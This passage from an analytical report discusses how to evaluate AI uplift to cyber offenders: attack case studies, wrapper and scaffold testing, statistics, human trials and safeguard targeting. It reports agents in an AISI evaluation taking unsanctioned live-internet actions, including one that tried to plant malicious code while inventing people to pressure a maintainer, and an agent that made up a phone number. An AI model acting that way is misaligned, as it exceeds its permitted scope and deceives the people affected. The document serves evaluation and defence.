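Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post). That seems right, since fake interviews, stolen passwords and malicious downloads are all older techniques. But the hackers could still have used AI for those steps, for instance to write the interview materials, without leaving an obvious sign of it.

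The AI tool may also not have been essential, because the hackers already controlled a computer inside the company and might have found another route. If it was, the permissions Binance had given the tool may have mattered more than its model's capability. The company that deploys such a tool would have to test what an intruder could do with it, because a test of whether the model helps a criminal who asks for help wouldn't detect this risk.

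### Would the attacks have happened without AI?

The reports support only rough judgements about what each attacker could have done without AI:

| Case | Probably possible without AI | What AI may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Breaking into some of the same organisations | More victims in a month and ransom demands fitted to each one |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | The same kind of spying with more staff | More targets at once |
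| Firewall attacks, early 2026 | Guessing weak passwords on a large scale | Custom tools, and plans for what to do after getting in |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Unclear, because the activist's skills are unknown | The WordPress exploit, the search engine and the ability to work alone |
| Binance, October 2026 | Most or all of the attack | One step, using the victim's own tool |

In most of these cases, AI seems to have let the attackers do more of what they could already do. Anthropic similarly argues that when an attack needs less work from skilled people, targets that weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking.

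However, more AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic says a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its September 2026 report. People also continued to decide whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and tries to assess it from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The report has no matched group of attackers without AI, so its conclusions about uplift are expert judgements. It also can't separate the effect of Claude from that of the software around it, because nobody ran the same campaign with a different model or simpler software.

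The cases are much better evidence that something is possible, because a single confirmed attack can disprove a claim that no offender can carry one out. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts on cybercrime forums, up to the end of 2025, of models discovering new vulnerabilities. But the activist, the students and the criminals Google caught in May show that some offenders outside those forums were soon using AI for this kind of work.

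### Which attacks become public

Companies publish the cases that stand out. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Even if every detail is correct, a collection like this can't show how often AI helps.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use a coding agent and 30 of them break into an important target. If 25 out of 1,000 similar criminals succeed without an agent, the agent adds half a percentage point to the success rate. If only one succeeds without it, the agent adds 2.9 points. A company that published the ten most striking attacks by agent users could write the same report in both cases, so the report would not show how much the agent helped.

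A developer may also see only part of an operation. Anthropic says it could see only the use of Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, though it thinks other leading models would show similar patterns. If an attacker uses Claude for code and an open-weight model for planning, Anthropic may see only the code, and its reports would then understate the other model's contribution.

Even large datasets of AI misuse can be skewed by how the cases were found. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But Anthropic found the accounts through automatic safeguards and its own investigations, which are more likely to detect someone writing malware than someone writing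 ordinary code for a criminal business. The percentage could therefore be much lower among all criminals who use Claude.

Anthropic concludes from the same accounts that orchestration, meaning how well an attacker coordinates AI agents and tools, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. That could be because a good scaffold makes an attacker more dangerous. But well-funded and determined attackers are also more likely to build one, and they would be more dangerous even without it.

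These reports sometimes describe failures, especially of influence campaigns. One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. AI made the articles cheap to produce, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible response from real readers. The campaigns with the widest genuine reach distributed their material through state media, including radio and television.

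The published cases may also leave out some of the most capable attackers. Amazon and Google both learned about important operations because someone had left a server exposed. A more careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no account that a model developer could ban, and may leave investigators little evidence.

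## How should an evaluation account for wrappers?

An evaluator should test at least two models in each of several wrappers that a particular offender could get, and compare the results with what the same offender could do without AI. This shows how much the model and the wrapper each contribute, and how much the effect of one depends on the other. The test can't include wrappers that nobody has built yet, so the evaluator also needs a safety margin and a rule for when to test again.

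### Setting up the test

The evaluator starts by naming one actor and one harm. CSIS recommends also naming the obstacle the model might remove and the human or physical obstacles that would remain. For example, the actor might be a small extortion gang with basic computing skills, $1,000 to spend and nobody who can write exploits, and the harm might be copying customer records out of a small company's network within a week. A test for a state hacking group would need better wrappers and a much larger budget.

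The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success before seeing the results, because a different pass mark can change the conclusion. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and tested whether better models depended less on the harness. With one pass mark they clearly did (a correlation of −0.73), but with a stricter one there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

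Three wrappers would cover most of what this gang could use:

- **Plain chat:** a gang member asks questions and does the work.
- **Public agent:** the gang gives the task to an ordinary coding agent that anyone can download.
- **Expert-built system:** the gang rents the best system that a specialist could plausibly sell it.

The evaluator should tune the expert-built system separately for each model and score it on tasks not used for tuning. The evaluator should test plain chat with human participants, because an automated test would replace the people whose mistakes and corrections it is supposed to measure.

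The models tested should include the new one and the best one the gang can already get, which may be open-weight. The baseline without AI should keep all the ordinary tools. For the expert-built system, this means replacing the model with a simple program that tries the same tools in a fixed order, a comparison missing from the Incalmo study.

Averages from other studies are a poor substitute for testing each relevant model with each relevant wrapper. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But it estimated a single effect for each harness, so a harness that helped some models and hurt others could look average. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the model within a harness moved scores on long coding tasks by only 2.5 to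 5 points, and six of nine comparisons between pairs of models and harnesses reversed the ranking. Both results may be right for the models and harnesses studied, but an evaluator couldn't use either to predict how a new pair would perform.

### Budgets, intervals and checks

The evaluator should run each pair of model and wrapper at several spending limits, such as $1, $10 and $100 per attempt, and plot success against cost. A large budget can reveal abilities that don't show up with a small one. Readers can also use the curve to find the result for an offender with a particular amount of money. If the evaluator can afford only one budget, it should match what the offender could spend, including the cost of failed attempts.

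Every point on the curve needs an uncertainty interval. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces guidance on statistical models for benchmarks, warns that common methods can misstate uncertainty or confuse different kinds of performance. For example, the success rate on the tested networks is more certain than the success rate on all similar networks. *When Agents Fail* accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, keeping repeated runs of the same task together.

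Confidence intervals matter most when every attempt fails. If a model fails in all 40 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, an offender who made 20 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The evaluator should also read the records of successful runs. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at capture-the-flag tasks. They could verify a real exploit behind only 62–87% of the hidden strings the agents found, depending on the benchmark. Sometimes an agent had found the string exposed or remembered it. The count is slightly too strict, because it also excludes some answers that an agent had correctly worked out in its reasoning. An evaluation of misuse should count an unplanned route into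 a system if it would work on a real target, but it shouldn't count a remembered answer.

Readers can interpret a result only if they know the set-up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist and show how small shortfalls can compound. If nine separate settings each preserve 90% of a model's ability, only 39% remains. Real settings interact, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

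Even minor details of the test setup can change a score. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes how American, British and Singaporean government testers ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to token limits and how their software read the answers.

### A worked example

The table gives invented success rates for the extortion gang at one spending limit.

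| Set-up | No AI | Older open-weight model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, or a web browser without AI | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Public agent | Not applicable | 20% | 40% |
| Expert-built system | 15%, with a simple program choosing the steps | 30% | 70% |

In a chat test, the new model would score 4 points higher than the older one, but in the expert-built system it adds 40 points. The full system adds 55 points over the best option without AI, which succeeds 15% of the time. The new model's gain over the older one is 20 points larger in the expert-built system than in the public agent, and this difference is the interaction between the two models and those two wrappers.

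How many runs would it take to detect these differences? For two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of independent runs for each is:

**n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.645 gives the test a 95% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Many studies accept an 80% chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. For the public agent, the rates are 20% and 40%:

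**n = 13.0 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.20² = 130 runs per model**

An interaction of the same size needs about twice as many, because chance affects four success rates instead of two:

**n = 13.0 × (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.20² = 267 runs per pair**

The four pairs would take 1,068 runs. The model fees would be about $11,000 at $10 per run, which is roughly AISI's average on its own cyber tasks.

The 267 runs have to be independent, ideally each on a different network. Repeated runs on one network add less information, since an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. With *m* runs per network and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Five runs per network with a correlation of 0.5 would triple the requirement to 801 runs per pair, on about 160 networks.

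Building that many realistic networks would probably cost far more than running the models. Testing every pair on the same networks should reduce the number needed, because a network that is hard for one pair tends to be hard for the others. A pilot study could estimate by how much. An evaluator with only 40 networks and one run on each could still publish the results, but a 40% success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

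### Allowing for wrappers that nobody has built

An evaluator who adds a safety margin assumes that someone will build a better wrapper and that the gain will resemble past gains. When Claude Opus 4.5 moved from the CORE-Agent wrapper to Claude Code, its success rate at reproducing scientific results rose from 42% to 78%. The margin can be based on the 36-point gain or on the odds of success, which became 4.9 times as high. For a model that succeeds 40% of the time in a test, the two methods give almost the same result, since adding 36 points gives 76% and multiplying the odds by 4.9 gives 77%.

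For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, adding 36 points gives 38%, while multiplying the odds gives 9%. The choice of scale therefore matters most at low success rates, where a developer is likely to call a model safe. Multiplying the odds also leaves a score of zero at zero, so the evaluator should apply the margin to the upper end of the interval. Either scale would be hard to defend as the only correct one, and publishing both results would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

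Past gains can also be a bad guide to how much a better wrapper will help. With only a command line, Claude Sonnet 4 captured something of value in 3 of Incalmo's 40 networks (8%). A margin of 4.9 times the odds would have predicted 28% with a better wrapper, but Incalmo reached 93%. The margin can also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking gain than a scaffold that made no difference. METR found no clear gain when it moved two models from its own scaffolds to the coding agents built by the models' developers.

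Another approach is to fix the elicitation effort, for example at 200 hours of engineering and $20,000 of computing for every new model. This makes results comparable over time and gives outsiders something definite to judge. It fails if criminals work harder than the evaluators, or if the team knows one company's models better than another's. The same 200 hours will also produce a better scaffold each year as coding agents improve. To measure that change, the evaluator could run each new model in both last year's wrapper and a newly tuned one. The difference would show how much a year of better tools had added, and could help set the next margin.

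Neither method removes the need to test again. CSIS recommends reassessing a system after material changes in a model's performance, but the wrapper can change while the model stays the same. Sensible triggers for a new test would include:

- a public scaffold that clearly beats the tested one on a small set of reference tasks
- a fall in prices that lets the same offender buy ten times as many tokens
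- a recorded attack, or a criminal product that verifiably works, beyond what the test said was possible

The price trigger uses a factor of ten because AISI found that each further gain of the same size took roughly ten times as many tokens. All of these triggers can come too late, because a gang can build a system privately and the first sign of it may be an attack.

### Benchmarks that measure uplift

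Many misuse benchmarks can't measure uplift because their tasks are too easy. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and unrestricted open-weight models were enough to solve most existing tasks. They define misuse uplift as an attacker's success rate using a strong model with safeguards, minus the attacker's success rate using a weak model that doesn't refuse.

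To make harder questions, researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. Scores on the biology questions correlated strongly with models' general ability in biology (0.94), whereas scores on an older benchmark barely did (0.11).

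The benchmark is useful for checking whether safeguards keep a strong model's knowledge from an attacker. Its uplift figures need more care. The weak models score badly partly because the researchers removed the questions those models could answer. The main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, is also far behind today's best open-weight models, so uplift over a current model could be much smaller. The researchers also treated agreement between strong models as proof of a correct answer, so a mistake those models shared would be scored as a correct answer. Because the questions are multiple-choice, the benchmark doesn't measure how much an agent would add by carrying out a task.

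### Trials with people

Trials with people measure uplift most directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, ideally with a government AI institute that can keep sensitive details private. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect is small enough to be acceptable, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect.

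The sample size needed depends on how small an effect the study must detect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, the formula above requires about 77 people per group to detect a rise to 25%, and about 715 per group to detect a rise to 10%. A study large enough to detect a fivefold increase is feasible, but for a harm as serious as a biological weapon, a doubling would surely matter too.

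New models also arrive faster than researchers can run trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running another trial only when the prediction looks worrying. The prediction would need to account for the wrapper, because a formula based on people using chatbots could badly underestimate what they would achieve with agents.

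Trials could also distinguish a model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes having some non-experts write a plan without a model on the first day and revise it with one on the second. But people might improve their plans on the second day anyway, so the fairest comparison is with people who revise without a model.

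### Open-world evaluations

In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one long, realistic task outside the usual benchmark setting and closely study what it does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in the public scaffold OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They allowed people to step in when something unrelated to the agent's ability blocked it.

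The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The test cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it reorganised its work unprompted and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers discovered only by reading the logs that it had also invented a phone number for Apple's form.

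One success shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen or which model is better. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. For misuse, these evaluations would be a good way to find steps that a crossed test left out, such as opening accounts or waiting for a reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in chemical and biological evaluations, which generally test individual tools although a real workflow might combine several. Evaluators would still have to use harmless tasks, and a company reviewing an app doesn't act much like one trying to stop an intruder.

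### Scaffolds also change measured safety

An evaluator should test a model's safeguards both on its own and inside the wrapper. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three wrappers, and scored 60,112 answers. Two wrappers changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts for several copies of the model and then combined their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

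Part of the drop occurred because the map-reduce scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. In a follow-up test, restoring the options recovered 40–91% of the loss for four of the five models and none for the fifth. So a lower score didn't necessarily mean that the model had become less safe.

The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. More relevant to misuse, Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when asked directly and 83.2% in map-reduce. Gringras did not test whether these changes would help someone commit a crime, and he built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. The results still give evaluators good reason not to assume that a model will refuse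 as often in an agent as it does in a chat.

### What criminal markets can add

Prices and sales can show which wrappers offenders find useful, including ones evaluators haven't thought of. If buyers keep paying a seller much more than the underlying model would cost them, they probably value something in the wrapper. That might be tested prompts or customer support, or only a way past refusals. Evaluators could buy the product, where the law allows, and test it with its usual model and with another model.

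Repeat purchases are better evidence that a product works than advertised prices or user counts, since some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Complaints can show when a product stopped working. Evaluators can also watch which services fail when a supplier withdraws a model.

Market signals work better as reasons to run a new test than as measurements of uplift. A falling price, for example, could mean that a wrapper has become cheap to make or that nobody wants it.

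### Objections to testing wrappers

Evaluators can't test every wrapper and don't need to. They are trying to find roughly the best result a particular actor could get, so a few strong wrappers are more useful than dozens of weak ones. They can keep improving the strongest until further work stops helping. A team can still miss a better result if everyone on it is pursuing the same poor idea, which is a reason to let a second team start from scratch.

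Others could steal or copy a strong attack system built for an evaluation. Evaluators can reduce this risk by starting from public tools, keeping the finished system on isolated computers and publishing its success rate without its code. This secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing full logs to allow such checks, but the log of a successful attack could serve as instructions. A small group of vetted reviewers could check those logs instead.

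To limit costs, an evaluator could first run a small test of the new model in a public agent. They would need the full crossed test only if the upper end of the interval plus the safety margin reached a dangerous level. Human trials would come last, for harms in which a person still has to do much of the work.

The most serious objection is that agents can harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation with 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

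The wrapper contributed to the incident. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible by the intended route, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

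AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. It now plans tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. These measures should allow realistic tests to continue, though an agent with fewer tools may score lower than an attacker's agent would. Evaluators could partly offset this by keeping copies of common tools inside the test network.

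During the incident, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. An evaluator who counted them as separate attempts would be too confident in the result.

### Which part should safeguards target?

CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the particular barrier that AI is weakening. A crossed test can help identify that barrier by showing how much an offender would lose if one part of the system became unavailable.

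| Target | Possible measures | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusals, or limits on who can use it | Older models do much worse in the same wrapper | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Account access | Identity checks, monitoring and bans | Offenders depend on a company's hosted model | Offenders can steal accounts or spread work across several |
| Seller | Arrests, website seizures and removal of adverts | Buyers can't build the wrapper themselves | Sellers return or rivals replace them |
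| Tool maker | Safer default settings, or limits on specialised attack tools | Few people can build an equivalent | Defenders need many of the same tools |

Measures aimed at models can affect every wrapper that uses them, including private ones. These measures seem to slow offenders down, judging by complaints on cybercrime forums. But a developer that blocks all requests resembling an attack would also block people protecting their own systems.

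Monitoring whole accounts can catch patterns that no single request reveals. Brown and colleagues found this approach promising for misuse spread across many conversations. But it depends on linking those conversations to one person, which is difficult if the offender uses stolen access keys, as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report did.

Action against sellers worked with Blackhole, and it can work against AI services without any change to the model. A service that only adds a brand name and a payment page would probably be as easy to replace as a booter, but one that depends on a skilled team's constant updates might be harder to replace.

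Restrictions on tool makers are usually the hardest to justify. Coding agents and penetration-testing software have many legitimate users, and copies of public code remain available after its author withdraws it. Restrictions make more sense for a specialised attack system that few people could reproduce.

In the worked example, restricting the new model would leave the gang with the older one and cut its success in the expert-built system from 70% to 30%. If the older model had already reached 65% in that system, the same restriction would cut success by only 5 percentage points. Taking away the expert-built system would then reduce the gang's success more, because the gang would be left with a public agent that succeeds at most 40% of the time.
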